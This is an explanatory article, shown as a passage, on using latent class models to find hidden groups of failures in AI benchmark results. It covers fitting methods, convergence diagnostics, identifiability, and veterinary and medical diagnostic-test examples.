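# Latent class models for finding hidden groups of failures in AI evaluation data

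## Why an average score can hide distinct groups of failures

A latent class model is a statistical model that sorts things into groups nobody has observed directly, using several yes-or-no or other categorical outcomes for each thing. Biostatisticians have long used such models to look for subtypes among patients who share a diagnosis. The same mathematics applies to AI evaluation, in which a tester runs a system on the questions or tasks of a benchmark (its items) and marks each answer as a pass or a fail. Testers usually report the average score, which shows how many answers failed but not whether the failures are spread across everything the system does or concentrated on one kind of input. A failure group is a set of inputs on which a system fails in a similar way. AI researchers also call it a slice, cluster, subpopulation or failure mode.

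### Two systems that both pass 90% of the time

Suppose two systems are tested on a benchmark of 100 items. The random system has a 10% chance of failing each item. The fixed system always fails the same ten items and passes the other 90. Both score about 90, so a single run can't distinguish them, but a second run can. Over two runs, the random system should fail about one item twice, 18 items once and 81 items never, while the fixed system fails the same ten items twice and no item just once.

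In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point about agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They propose a score called outcome consistency. The tester runs each task several times, takes the share *p* of runs that succeed, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages over tasks. The score is 1 if every task always passes or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds in exactly half its runs. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, uses simpler counts: cases right on every attempt, cases right on at least one, and cases where all attempts agree, whether right or wrong. These measures differ between the two systems even though their average scores are the same.

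| Expected result | Random system | Fixed system |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 90% | 90% |
| Items that pass on all five runs | 59% | 90% |
| Items that pass at least once in five runs | 99.999% | 90% |
| Items with the same outcome on all five runs | 59% | 100% |
| Outcome consistency, over many runs | 0.64 | 1 |

Which system is worse depends on how it is used and on the mix of requests. If the user can recognise a failure, trying again helps the random system, leaving 1% of items unsolved after two attempts and 0.1% after three, but it doesn't help the fixed system. But someone who knows the ten bad items can avoid using the fixed system for them and trust it with the rest. If half of a hospital's requests resemble the ten bad items, the fixed system's pass rate there drops to 50%, while the random system's stays at 90%.

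In a safety test, the random system and the fixed system can both have a harmful-compliance rate of 10% but need different defences. The random system has a 10% chance of complying each time it receives any harmful request, so an attacker who keeps repeating a request has a 90% chance of success within 22 tries. The fixed system always complies with the same tenth of the requests and never with the rest.

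Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but may still be unacceptable when it acts alone. In a companion article, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictability stopped mattering. They focus on random failures, but the fixed system fails the same people every time and still earns a perfect consistency score. A high consistency score therefore doesn't rule out a concentrated group of failures.

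Real systems fall between the two. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared recorded benchmark scores with fresh repeats of the same tasks. For the model Sonnet, on 87 tasks, the variance between tasks was 0.143 and the variance between repeats of one task was 0.040, so 78% of the total lay between tasks, compared with 0% for the random system and 100% for the fixed one. Only about a quarter of the tasks changed score noticeably from run to run. The average across all tasks moved by 0.03 or less for every model tested, because recorded passes that failed on a repeat offset recorded failures that passed.

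A large variance between tasks does not prove that a distinct group of failures exists, because tasks that range smoothly from easy to hard would also produce it. If ten items always fail, a single column of passes and fails is not enough to determine whether they share one cause or have ten separate causes.

### The table of units and indicators

According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, every AI evaluation ends in a table with a row for each system, a column for each item, and an outcome in each cell. Latent class analysis uses more general terms: a "unit" is the thing the analyst wants to sort, and an "indicator" is one recorded outcome for that unit. The analyst decides what to treat as units and indicators.

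Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* is a table of this kind with no missing entries. It holds the results of 71 language models, most of them now old, on 13,868 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. In the excerpt below, questions are the units and models are the indicators.

| Question | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Instant 1.2 | Jamba Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Correct, all 71 models |
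|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How would a court rule on extra signatures for new candidates? | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0% |
| Which of two scenarios describes a clear moral wrong? | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 65% |
| What is true of monopolistic competition? | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 99% |

When the units are items, the analyst looks for questions that the same models get wrong. The question about signatures may be very hard, or its answer key may be wrong. Only the two Qwen models get the question about moral scenarios wrong. One such row isn't evidence of a pattern, but several hundred would suggest that the Qwen family shares a weakness on a certain kind of question.

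An analyst can instead treat the models as the units and the questions they fail as indicators, to find which models fail alike. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, an online essay about a method that places models on a scale of ability and items on a scale of difficulty, gives one reason to do this, which is that a model that fails easy items and passes much harder ones is surprising even when its total score is ordinary. However, grouping models means estimating many more probabilities from far fewer units. A latent class model estimates a failure probability for every indicator in every class, so three classes of models would require 41,604 probabilities estimated from 71 models, whereas three classes of questions would require 213 estimated from 13,868 questions.

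The units can also be prompts put to a single system, with the aim of finding what sort of request makes it fail. The indicators are then several checks on each response (did it state a falsehood, did it reveal private data) or repeated runs of the same prompt. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses rewordings as its repeats and recommends separate scores for whether a model answers a question correctly in every wording, on average across wordings, and in at least one wording. Identical repeats carry less information than different checks because their order means nothing, so they contribute only a count of failures. They can separate prompts that often fail from prompts that seldom fail, but not two kinds of failure that occur at the same rate.

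The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter notes that, for agents, each row of the table stands for a model together with its scaffold, the software that supplies tools and manages the steps. A shared failure may therefore come from the scaffold. Missing cells can also affect the groups, because they aren't always missing at random. In LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with 72 models and 1,055 problems, only 88.8% of the cells have entries because older models took an earlier, shorter version. Analysts who treat those gaps as random could mistake a model's age for a class.

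### Hidden groups and the terms for inferring them

Some subgroups are known in advance. Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research* gives the example of an algorithm that tells female from male faces with 90% accuracy, but errs on 34.5% of darker-skinned female faces and 0.8% of lighter-skinned male ones. Anyone whose data include skin tone and sex can find that gap by computing the error rate for each group. A hidden subgroup has no such label, so the analyst has to infer its members from the pattern of outcomes, with no list of true members to check the result against.

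A mixture model is the usual statistical tool for this. It assumes that each unit comes from one of several unobserved distributions, as the heights in a crowd come from one distribution for men and another for women. A latent class model is a mixture model for categorical indicators that also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once a unit's class is known, knowing some of its indicators doesn't help predict the others. Many studies of AI failures group them by other methods. K-means clustering, for example, assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres and doesn't model the probability of each outcome.

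Suppose a tester runs the 100 items twice, and ten fail both times while 90 pass both times. The likelihood of a description is the probability it gives to the data. One description has two classes, where a tenth of the items always fail and the rest always pass. It gives each double failure a probability of 0.1 and each double pass a probability of 0.9. Another description has no classes, and every item has a one in ten chance of failing on each run. It gives each double failure a probability of 0.01 and each double pass 0.81. Multiplied over all 100 items, the two-class description makes the data about 130 trillion times as probable.

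A prior is the probability an analyst assigns to a description before seeing the data. The posterior is the probability afterwards, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. An analyst who started with odds of a million to one against the two classes would end with odds of about 130 million to one in favour.

That comparison was easy because both descriptions were given in full, with their numbers. In practice the analyst doesn't know the class sizes or failure probabilities and has to search over possible values. The likelihood and the posterior may each have several peaks, or modes, which are locally best solutions. A program that climbs the nearest peak can miss a higher one elsewhere. The search also doesn't cover rival explanations, such as a smooth range of difficulty, so the analyst has to fit those separately.

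The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced latent class analysis in 1950, in work on the attitudes of American soldiers in the Second World War. He wanted to explain why answers to different survey questions were associated. He proposed that respondents belong to a few unobserved types, and that these types fully explain the association, so answers are unrelated among respondents of the same type. Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry explained the theory in full in *Latent Structure Analysis* (1968), and in 1974 the statistician Leo Goodman developed a practical way to find the parameter values with the highest likelihood.

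### The case for publishing item-level results

None of these methods can work from an average score alone. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that testers should by default publish the content of each item, the test conditions, each response and each score. Every benchmark run already produces this material, but testers routinely discard it once they have the aggregate score.

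Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, likewise call example-level data rare in current reporting. Their shared repository covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but the file of individual results is optional. Some of the shortage exists because results are withheld. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter mentions leaderboards, including the Russian-language MERA, that collect results for each item but keep them private.

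Even so, more response data is becoming available. The position paper comes with OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* lists 92.1 million responses from 781 AI systems to 8.4 million items. In a single table of systems by items, the Data Bank's responses would fill at most 1.4% of the cells, so searching for failure groups is far more practical within one benchmark than across all of them.

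One objection to publishing item-level data is that test questions leak into training data and spoil the benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes held-out items, verified access and release after an embargo. Latent class analysis needs only the passes and fails, so a publisher could partly avoid the problem by replacing each question with a number. But an outsider who found a group could not then learn what its members have in common. The other objection is the extra work. For any single release, the paper's argument is more convincing than the objection, because the responses already exist and only need to be converted, checked and uploaded. The paper concedes that pooling and maintaining the data takes a lasting collective effort.

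Reading the items in a group can change what the group means. The OpenEval analysts applied k-means, which is not a mixture model, to a statistical summary of how models did on a set of simple deduction puzzles about which animal fears which. They found three clusters that followed the correct answer. In one, the answer to every puzzle was "sheep", and in another, the answer to almost all of them was "wolf". The models' bias towards particular animals explained part of their scores. Batzner and colleagues found a block of zero scores for Pythia, a family of open models, in the official records of one reasoning test. The recorded answers were empty, but when the researchers ran the models themselves, they got actual answers, with low scores above zero.

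Both groups were real patterns in the table, but neither reflected the weakness in reasoning that the scores appeared to show. Other groups are not even stable patterns, because a program set to fit four classes will return four whether or not the data contain them. The hard part is deciding when to trust a group that a model finds.

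## How a latent class model is defined and fitted

Suppose a tester gives an AI system a set of prompts and runs four automatic checks on each response. Check 1 fails if the response states a falsehood, check 2 if it reveals private data, check 3 if it ignores part of the instructions, and check 4 if it leaves out a needed warning. The prompts are the units and the checks are the indicators. Suppose also that 90% of the prompts belong to an ordinary class, where failures are rare, and the other 10% belong to a failure-prone class. The tester sees the check results but not which class each prompt belongs to.

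| | Class weight | Fails check 1 | Fails check 2 | Fails check 3 | Fails check 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary class | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Failure-prone class | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| All prompts | 1.00 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

A class weight is the share of units in a class, and the four failure probabilities beside it are the class's response profile. The bottom row is the weighted average of the two profiles. For example, check 1 fails on 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105, or 10.5%, of prompts. If a tester published only the bottom row, readers would see four modest failure rates and could not tell that a failure-prone class exists.

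### The probability of a response pattern

A response pattern is the full list of one unit's results. Let $y_j$ equal 1 if the unit fails indicator $j$ and 0 if it passes. A latent class model gives the pattern this probability:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_J)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \prod_{j=1}^{J}\theta_{jk}^{\,y_j}\,(1-\theta_{jk})^{1-y_j}$$

Here $J$ is the number of indicators (four), $K$ is the number of classes (two), $w_k$ is the weight of class $k$, and $\theta_{jk}$ is the probability that a unit in class $k$ fails indicator $j$. The exponents select the factor $\theta_{jk}$ for a failure and $1-\theta_{jk}$ for a pass. The product multiplies one of these factors per indicator, and the sum averages the products over the classes. *Sparse Latent Class Analysis for Dichotomous Responses* (Xu, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for yes-or-no indicators. *poLCA* (Linzer and Lewis), the manual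 for a package in the statistical language R, gives the general version for indicators with more than two outcomes, such as a grader's choice between "safe", "borderline" and "harmful".

The probability that a prompt fails checks 1 and 2 and passes checks 3 and 4 is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.002025 in the ordinary class and 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054 in the failure-prone class. Multiplying each probability by its class weight and adding the results gives 0.0018 + 0.0054 = 0.0072, or 72 prompts in every 10,000.

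The four probabilities can be multiplied only because the checks are independent within each class, a property called conditional independence. In the ordinary class, for example, the chance of failing check 2 is 5% whether or not check 1 failed. Across all prompts the two checks are strongly related, because a failure on check 1 makes it more likely that the prompt belongs to the failure-prone class. If the checks were unrelated, both would fail on 0.105 × 0.095, or 1.0%, of prompts. Both actually fail on 3.2%, and the whole excess comes from mixing the two classes. Fitting a latent class model means working backwards from such excesses to the classes that could have produced them.

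The same assumption can mislead the analyst. If one grader marks both check 1 and check 4 and misreads certain responses, those two checks will fail together for a reason unrelated to the prompt's class. The model can represent that link only through its classes, so the grader's habit may appear as a failure group.

### From a pattern to a class

Once the weights and profiles are known, Bayes' formula gives the probability that a particular unit belongs to class $k$. Writing $f_k(y)$ for the product of the unit's indicator probabilities in class $k$, it is

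$$P(k\mid y)=\frac{w_k\,f_k(y)}{\sum_{h=1}^{K} w_h\,f_h(y)}$$

For the prompt that fails only checks 1 and 2, the formula gives 0.0054 / 0.0072, or about 0.75. The table shows the same calculation for other patterns.

| Pattern | Ordinary prompts, per 10,000 | Failure-prone prompts, per 10,000 | Probability of the failure-prone class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every check | 6,579 | 36 | 0.005 |
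| Fails check 1 only | 346 | 54 | 0.13 |
| Fails checks 1 and 2 only | 18 | 54 | 0.75 |
| Fails checks 1, 2 and 3 only | 2 | 126 | 0.98 |
| Fails every check | 0.2 | 84 | 0.997 |

A failure on check 1 is 12 times as likely in the failure-prone class as in the ordinary one. Yet a prompt that fails only check 1 is probably ordinary, because the ordinary class is nine times as large and the prompt's three passes are more likely in that class. A prompt that fails only checks 1 and 2 is probably failure-prone, because prompts in the failure-prone class fail check 2 50% of the time, compared with 5% for ordinary prompts.

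These probabilities are more informative than a list of members. If the tester put every prompt in its more probable class, they would miss 35% of the failure-prone prompts, and 14% of the prompts they labelled failure-prone would be ordinary. This would happen even with exactly the right weights and profiles, because four checks are too few to classify the prompts more accurately. A researcher reading a reported group to find out what its members share should therefore expect some misclassified prompts, and it helps to begin with those that have the highest membership probability.

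### Expectation-maximisation

The tester has only the patterns and must estimate the weights and profiles, usually by finding the values that make the observed patterns most probable. Multiplying thousands of small probabilities produces numbers too small for a computer to handle, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities and maximise that sum, called the log-likelihood.

No simple formula gives the answer, but two halves of the problem are easy. If the tester knew each prompt's class, counting would give the weights and profiles. If the tester knew the weights and profiles, Bayes' formula would give the classes. The expectation-maximisation algorithm, or EM, alternates between the two:

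1. Choose starting values for the weights and profiles, usually at random.
2. In the E step (expectation), use Bayes' formula to calculate every unit's probability of belonging to each class.
3. In the M step (maximisation), treat those probabilities as fractional memberships and count. A class's new weight is its average membership over all units. Its new failure probability on a check is the total membership of the units that fail the check, divided by the total membership of all units.
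4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood stops rising.

Suppose the tester's data match the four-check example exactly, and the program starts with two classes of equal weight, one failing each check with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. In the first E step, a prompt that passes every check gets a membership of 0.09 in the class with more failures. A prompt with one failure gets 0.46, and one with two gets 0.89. The M step then lowers that class's weight from 0.50 to 0.26 and its failure probability on check 1 from 0.50 to 0.30. The true values are 0.10 and 0.60, so the weight is now closer to its true value, but the failure probability is further away. The second round lowers the weight only slightly, from 0.262 to 0.255. A round that started at the true values would leave them unchanged.

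Small changes from one round to the next are therefore poor evidence that the algorithm has converged. The R package documented in *Polytomous Variable Latent Class Analysis* (Linzer and Lewis, 2026) has a strict default tolerance. It stops when a round raises the log-likelihood by less than 0.0000000001, or after 1,000 rounds. Some models need more rounds. The manual's example of a four-class model of 1,202 people's attitudes to surveys allows 15,000, with a looser tolerance.

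Starting values matter for two reasons. If both classes start with the same profile, the E step can't distinguish them and the M step gives them identical profiles again, so the program never separates them. Random starting values prevent this. EM also never moves to a lower likelihood, so it may stop at a local maximum below the highest one. Linzer and Lewis warn that this problem grows with the number of classes, and they strongly advise running the program several times and keeping the solution with the highest likelihood. By default, the package runs EM only once.

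### Priors and Gibbs sampling

EM returns one best set of values. A Bayesian analysis needs a prior for every unknown and returns a posterior, which also shows how plausible other values are. The usual prior for a failure probability is a beta distribution, whose two settings, $a$ and $b$, act like $a$ failures and $b$ passes added to the data. Setting both to 1 makes every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible before any data are included.

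The class weights must add up to 1, so they need a joint prior. This is usually the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several shares. Setting its parameter to 1 makes every combination of class weights equally plausible (Frühwirth-Schnatter and Malsiner-Walli, 2018, *From here to infinity*). A value of 4 favours solutions in which every class has members, while a value close to 0 favours leaving some classes empty, so the setting affects the choice of how many classes to report.

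The posterior for a latent class model is too complicated to write as a usable formula, so analysts draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program produces a long sequence of draws, called a chain. Each draw is a complete set of weights and profiles and depends on the draw before it. Analysts discard the early draws as warm-up because they still reflect the starting point.

Gibbs sampling is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that updates one group of unknowns at a time, given the current values of the rest. For a latent class model, each sweep has three parts:

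1. Given every unit's current class, draw each failure probability from a beta distribution. If 100 prompts are currently in the failure-prone class and 60 of them fail check 1, a prior with both settings at 1 leads to a beta distribution with settings 61 and 41. Draws from it centre on 0.60 and typically miss that centre by about 0.05.
2. Given the same memberships, draw the class weights from a Dirichlet distribution whose settings are the class sizes plus the prior's settings.
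3. Given the new weights and profiles, calculate each unit's membership probabilities by Bayes' formula and assign the unit to one class at random with those probabilities.

A prompt that fails only checks 1 and 2 thus lands in the failure-prone class in about three sweeps out of four. EM would give it a membership of 0.75 in every round, whereas Gibbs sampling assigns the whole prompt to one class in each sweep, and the profiles shift a little when it changes class. The spread of the sampled profiles therefore includes the uncertainty about memberships. If a class loses all its members, the program draws its profile from the prior until a unit joins it again. In their simulations, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Malsiner-Walli discarded 8,000 sweeps and kept the next 8,000. They also used k-means clustering, first to choose the initial memberships and then, after sampling, to number the classes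 consistently across draws.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the memberships summed out

Gibbs sampling can be slow because a class's current members keep its profile from moving far, and its current profile keeps most of those members from changing class. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves all the weights and profiles together. It treats their current values as the position of a ball on a landscape whose valleys are the regions of high posterior probability. The program gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while, and usually accepts the end point as the next draw.

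Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs the slope of the posterior probability, but class memberships have no slope because each prompt is in one class or another. *Latent Discrete Parameters*, a chapter in the guide to Stan, a widely used program for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, describes a solution: sum over the possible memberships before sampling. For each prompt, the analyst adds up the probability of its response pattern under every class, weighted by class size, which gives the formula for a response pattern above. Only the class sizes and profiles remain to be sampled, and these vary smoothly.

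After sampling, the analyst estimates the class membership probabilities by applying Bayes' formula to each draw and averaging the results. This is more precise than counting Gibbs assignments, especially for unlikely memberships. A prompt that passes every check has a 0.005 probability of being failure-prone, so Gibbs sampling would place it in that class about five times in 1,000 sweeps, and the count would vary widely by chance. Averaging instead uses the probability calculated from each of the 1,000 draws.

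Stan's guide illustrates the method with a model by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, in which several raters sort items into categories and sometimes err. The hidden class is the item's true category, and the formula matches that of a latent class model. The guide reports that this version converges quickly from widely scattered starting points, unlike Gibbs sampling of the memberships. This result doesn't fully apply to a search for failure groups. The recommended prior for the rater model favours raters who do better than chance, which ties each class to a named category. Failure groups have no names in advance, so two chains can find the same groups and number them differently.

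### Measuring agreement between chains with R-hat

A single chain may look settled while it explores only part of the posterior. Analysts therefore run several chains from scattered starting points and compare them. The standard comparison is R-hat, which an analyst calculates separately for each quantity of interest, such as the failure-prone class's probability of failing check 1. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, give the formula:

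$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}\,W+\frac{1}{N}\,B}{W}}$$

$N$ is the number of draws in each chain, $W$ is the variance of the draws within a chain, averaged over the chains, and $B$ is $N$ times the variance of the chains' means. The numerator estimates the variance of the pooled draws, so R-hat is roughly their spread divided by the spread within a typical chain. When the chains agree, pooling adds no spread and R-hat is close to 1. In the current version, the analyst first splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, which also reveals a chain that is still drifting.

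Suppose four chains each produce draws with a standard deviation of 0.05. If all four centre on 0.60, R-hat is about 1. If two centre on 0.60 and two on 0.50, it is about 1.46. Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains and accepting a result only if R-hat is below 1.01. The older limit of 1.1 allowed much more disagreement between chains. In long chains, R-hat reaches 1.1 when the spread among the chains' means is nearly half the spread within a chain, and 1.01 when it is about a seventh.

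The older formula also misses some disagreements between chains. In a simulation, Vehtari and colleagues gave one of four chains a third of the variance of the others but the same mean. Over 1,000 repetitions, the older R-hat stayed well under 1.1. Their improved version replaces the draws with their ranks and also compares how far draws lie from the median, so it detects chains that differ only in spread. They also ask for an effective sample size above 400. Neighbouring draws in a chain tend to be similar, so the effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would carry as much information as the chain's draws.

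Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, still call diagnosing convergence an essentially unsolved problem. They calculate R-hat at each part of a quantity's distribution instead of once for the whole, and show that this catches some failures other versions miss. No version can detect a mode that every chain has missed. For latent class models, R-hat can also give a false alarm, because chains that number the same classes differently will appear to disagree.

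### How many indicators the model needs

Some data can't determine the classes, however well the program searches. The simplest test is to check that the model has no more parameters than the data have free values. A model with $K$ classes and $J$ yes-or-no indicators has $KJ$ failure probabilities and $K-1$ free weights, because the weights add up to 1. With two classes and four indicators, that makes nine parameters. Four indicators have 16 possible patterns, whose shares also add up to 1, so the data contain 15 free values. Nine is less than 15, so the model passes this test.

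With only two checks, the same model has five parameters but the data have only three free cells, so many different pairs of classes fit equally well. Both rows below give a 10.5% failure rate on check 1, a 9.5% failure rate on check 2, and a 3.225% rate of failing both.

| Description | Weight of the failure-prone class | Its failure probabilities | The ordinary class's failure probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
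| Original example | 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.05 and 0.05 |
| Alternative | 0.25 | 0.375 and 0.3425 | 0.015 and 0.0125 |

Testing more prompts wouldn't help, because the two descriptions predict exactly the same results. The tester could not tell whether the failure group held a tenth or a quarter of the prompts.

A third check brings the count to seven parameters and seven free cells, and the equations then have a solution. Let $c_{12}$ be the excess rate at which checks 1 and 2 fail together, compared with unrelated checks, and define $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$ in the same way. Let $t$ be the average product of the three results after subtracting each check's failure rate. If $w$ is the weight of the failure-prone class, a little algebra gives

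$$\frac{t^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}}=\frac{(1-2w)^2}{w(1-w)}$$

For checks 1, 2 and 3 in the example, the left side is 7.11. Only $w=0.1$ and $w=0.9$ satisfy the equation, and these are the same solution with the class numbers swapped. Once the weight is known, the excess rates give the gap between the two classes' failure rates on each check, and the overall failure rates then give the rate in each class. The method does not work if one of the checks fails equally often in both classes, because two of the excess rates are then zero and the other two checks are not enough to determine the classes.

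When only two indicators are available, an analyst can add assumptions instead. *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?* (Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau, 2008) describes one way to do this, which is to divide the units into known groups. The class weights must differ between the groups, but the failure probabilities within each class must be the same in every group. A tester with two checks could group prompts into English and French, but only if the checks worked equally well in both languages.

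A latent class model can have fewer parameters than there are free cells and still have parameters that the data cannot determine. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, recall an example from Leo Goodman with three classes and four yes-or-no indicators. It has 14 parameters and 15 free cells, but the distributions it can produce vary in only 13 independent directions, so infinitely many sets of parameters predict the same data. A tester who fitted three classes to the four checks above would have the same problem.

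Allman and colleagues prove a condition that does guarantee an answer. For $r$ classes and $p$ yes-or-no indicators, the parameters are generically identifiable, apart from the numbering of the classes, if

$$p \ge 2\lceil \log_2 r\rceil+1$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

| Classes | Indicators that suffice | Parameters | Free cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 17 | 31 |
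| 4 | 5 | 23 | 31 |
| 8 | 7 | 63 | 127 |

Their proof sorts the indicators into three bundles and treats each bundle as one indicator with many outcomes. It then applies Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables. Each bundle contributes its number of possible outcomes or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. The parameters are generically identifiable if these three numbers add up to at least two more than twice the number of classes.

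This version also covers indicators with more than two outcomes. The four checks can be bundled as check 1 alone, check 2 alone, and checks 3 and 4 together, which gives 2, 2 and 4 outcomes. The total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 with two classes, which meets the required 6, but 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 with three classes, which is short of the required 8.

The guarantee requires that the indicators be independent within each class and that the analyst already know the number of classes. "Generically" means that the guarantee can fail for exceptional parameter values, which make up a vanishingly small part of all the possibilities. One exception is when two classes have identical profiles, since units can move between them without changing any prediction. Allman and colleagues argue that real data are unlikely to come from an exceptional case. Real data can still come close to one, and separating two classes with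 nearly equal profiles may require an enormous sample.

Identifiability also concerns what an analyst could learn from unlimited data. For a finite sample, Linzer and Lewis add the rule that the parameters must not outnumber the units. An analyst therefore can't sort the 71 MMLU models into three classes by their results on every question, because the model would have more than 71 parameters. Xu and colleagues note that when the model's form is correct, the errors in the estimates shrink with the square root of the number of units, so halving them takes four times as many prompts. The precision of estimates for a small failure group depends on the size of that group, so 1,000 prompts supply only about 100 from the failure-prone class.

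Kreuter and colleagues were able to check a fitted latent class model against the true answers, which is rarely possible. They surveyed about 1,000 University of Maryland graduates, asking three questions about bad grades, one of them deliberately vague, and compared the answers with the university's transcripts. A two-class model fitted without the transcripts correctly picked out the worst question, but its estimates of how often each question produced a wrong answer were less accurate. This was a hard test because the model had only three indicators, the minimum needed to identify two classes, and a single survey can't establish a general rule. Still, the result is a reason to trust a fitted profile more on which checks a group fails most than on the exact failure rates.

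## What latent classes have shown in medicine

Doctors and vets use latent class models to estimate how often diagnostic tests err when no test is perfect, and to divide patients who share a diagnosis into subtypes. They often lack a record to check their classes against, such as the university transcripts that survey researchers had for Maryland graduates.

### Judging diagnostic tests without a perfect reference

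To find out how often a blood test misses an infection, a researcher needs to know who is infected. When no test can determine this for certain, the researcher can treat infection status as the hidden class and the test results as indicators. The weight of the infected class is the prevalence. A test's sensitivity is its probability of a positive result in the infected class, and its specificity is its probability of a negative result in the uninfected class.

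Two tests on one population can't determine the classes, just as two checks on one set of prompts couldn't. In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter proposed solving this with known groups, by giving the same two tests to two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out the assumptions of their design. Prevalence must differ between the populations, each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both, and the tests must be conditionally independent given infection status. The probability that both tests are positive in population $i$ is then

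$$P(T_1^+,T_2^+)=Se_1\,Se_2\,p_i+(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)(1-p_i)$$

Here $Se$ is sensitivity, $Sp$ is specificity and $p_i$ is the prevalence in population $i$. The first term covers infected animals that both tests catch, and the second covers healthy animals that both tests wrongly flag. The other three combinations of results have similar formulas. The researcher has to estimate six unknowns, four accuracies and two prevalences, and the two populations supply six free values, three each.

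Suppose test 1 has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, test 2 has 0.80 and 0.98, and the infection affects 10% of herd A and 40% of herd B.

| Result, per 1,000 animals | Herd A | Herd B |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 73 | 289 |
| Only test 1 positive | 62 | 101 |
| Only test 2 positive | 25 | 43 |
| Both tests negative | 840 | 567 |

The researcher sees only these counts. The tests behave identically in both herds, so the columns differ only because herd B has more infected animals, and that difference lets the model separate the two classes. If both herds had the same prevalence, the second column would just repeat the first. As before, swapping the two classes gives a second solution, but here it would make both tests worse than chance.

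With $R$ tests and $S$ populations, there are $2R+S$ parameters and $S(2^R-1)$ free values. The free values are at least as numerous as the parameters when

$$S\ge\frac{R}{2^{R-1}-1}$$

*Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* credits Hui and Walter with the condition that two tests need two populations, while three or more tests need only one.

Conditional independence often fails in practice. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons: different tests may measure the same biological marker, or all of them may work less well in mild cases. Suppose the two tests tend to miss the same infected animals, so that both miss 6% of them instead of the 2% expected from independent tests, while each test's own sensitivity stays the same. Fitting the Hui and Walter model to unlimited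 data from the two herds would then give these estimates:

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of test 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity of test 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Prevalence in herd A | 10% | 9.4% |
| Prevalence in herd B | 40% | 37.7% |
| Infected animals that both tests miss | 6% | 0.7% |

The model makes both tests look more accurate than they are and barely accounts for the animals that both tests miss. Checking the model's fit can't reveal this error, because its six parameters reproduce the six free values in the data exactly. Two AI graders that miss the same failures would look too accurate for the same reason.

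It is safer to decide in advance which tests are likely to err together, based on how they work. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of a bacterial infection in sheep and goats, did this with four tests. Two of them measured the same biological process, so the researchers added terms that let their errors be correlated, and they did the same for the other two. Four tests on one population give enough information to estimate some extra terms, but the two-test design does not. Even with such terms, the estimates depend partly on the researcher's choice of model, as *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* cautions.

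### Two classes of acute respiratory distress syndrome

Researchers know in advance what the classes mean in diagnostic testing, but not when they search for disease subtypes or groups of failures. The best-developed medical example of a search for subtypes is in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a sudden failure of the lungs. Doctors diagnose it from low blood oxygen and cloudy areas in both lungs on a scan. Outside COVID-19, no drug has proved effective against it, possibly because the diagnosis covers patients with different underlying biology.

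In 2014 Carolyn Calfee and colleagues looked for subtypes in ARMA and ALVEOLI, two American trials of ventilator settings. Their indicators were measured before the trial treatment began and included eight proteins in the blood, heart rate, blood pressure and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure. They left out all later events, including death. Researchers in this field call the method latent class analysis, but because many of the indicators are continuous, it is a more general mixture model than the one defined earlier.

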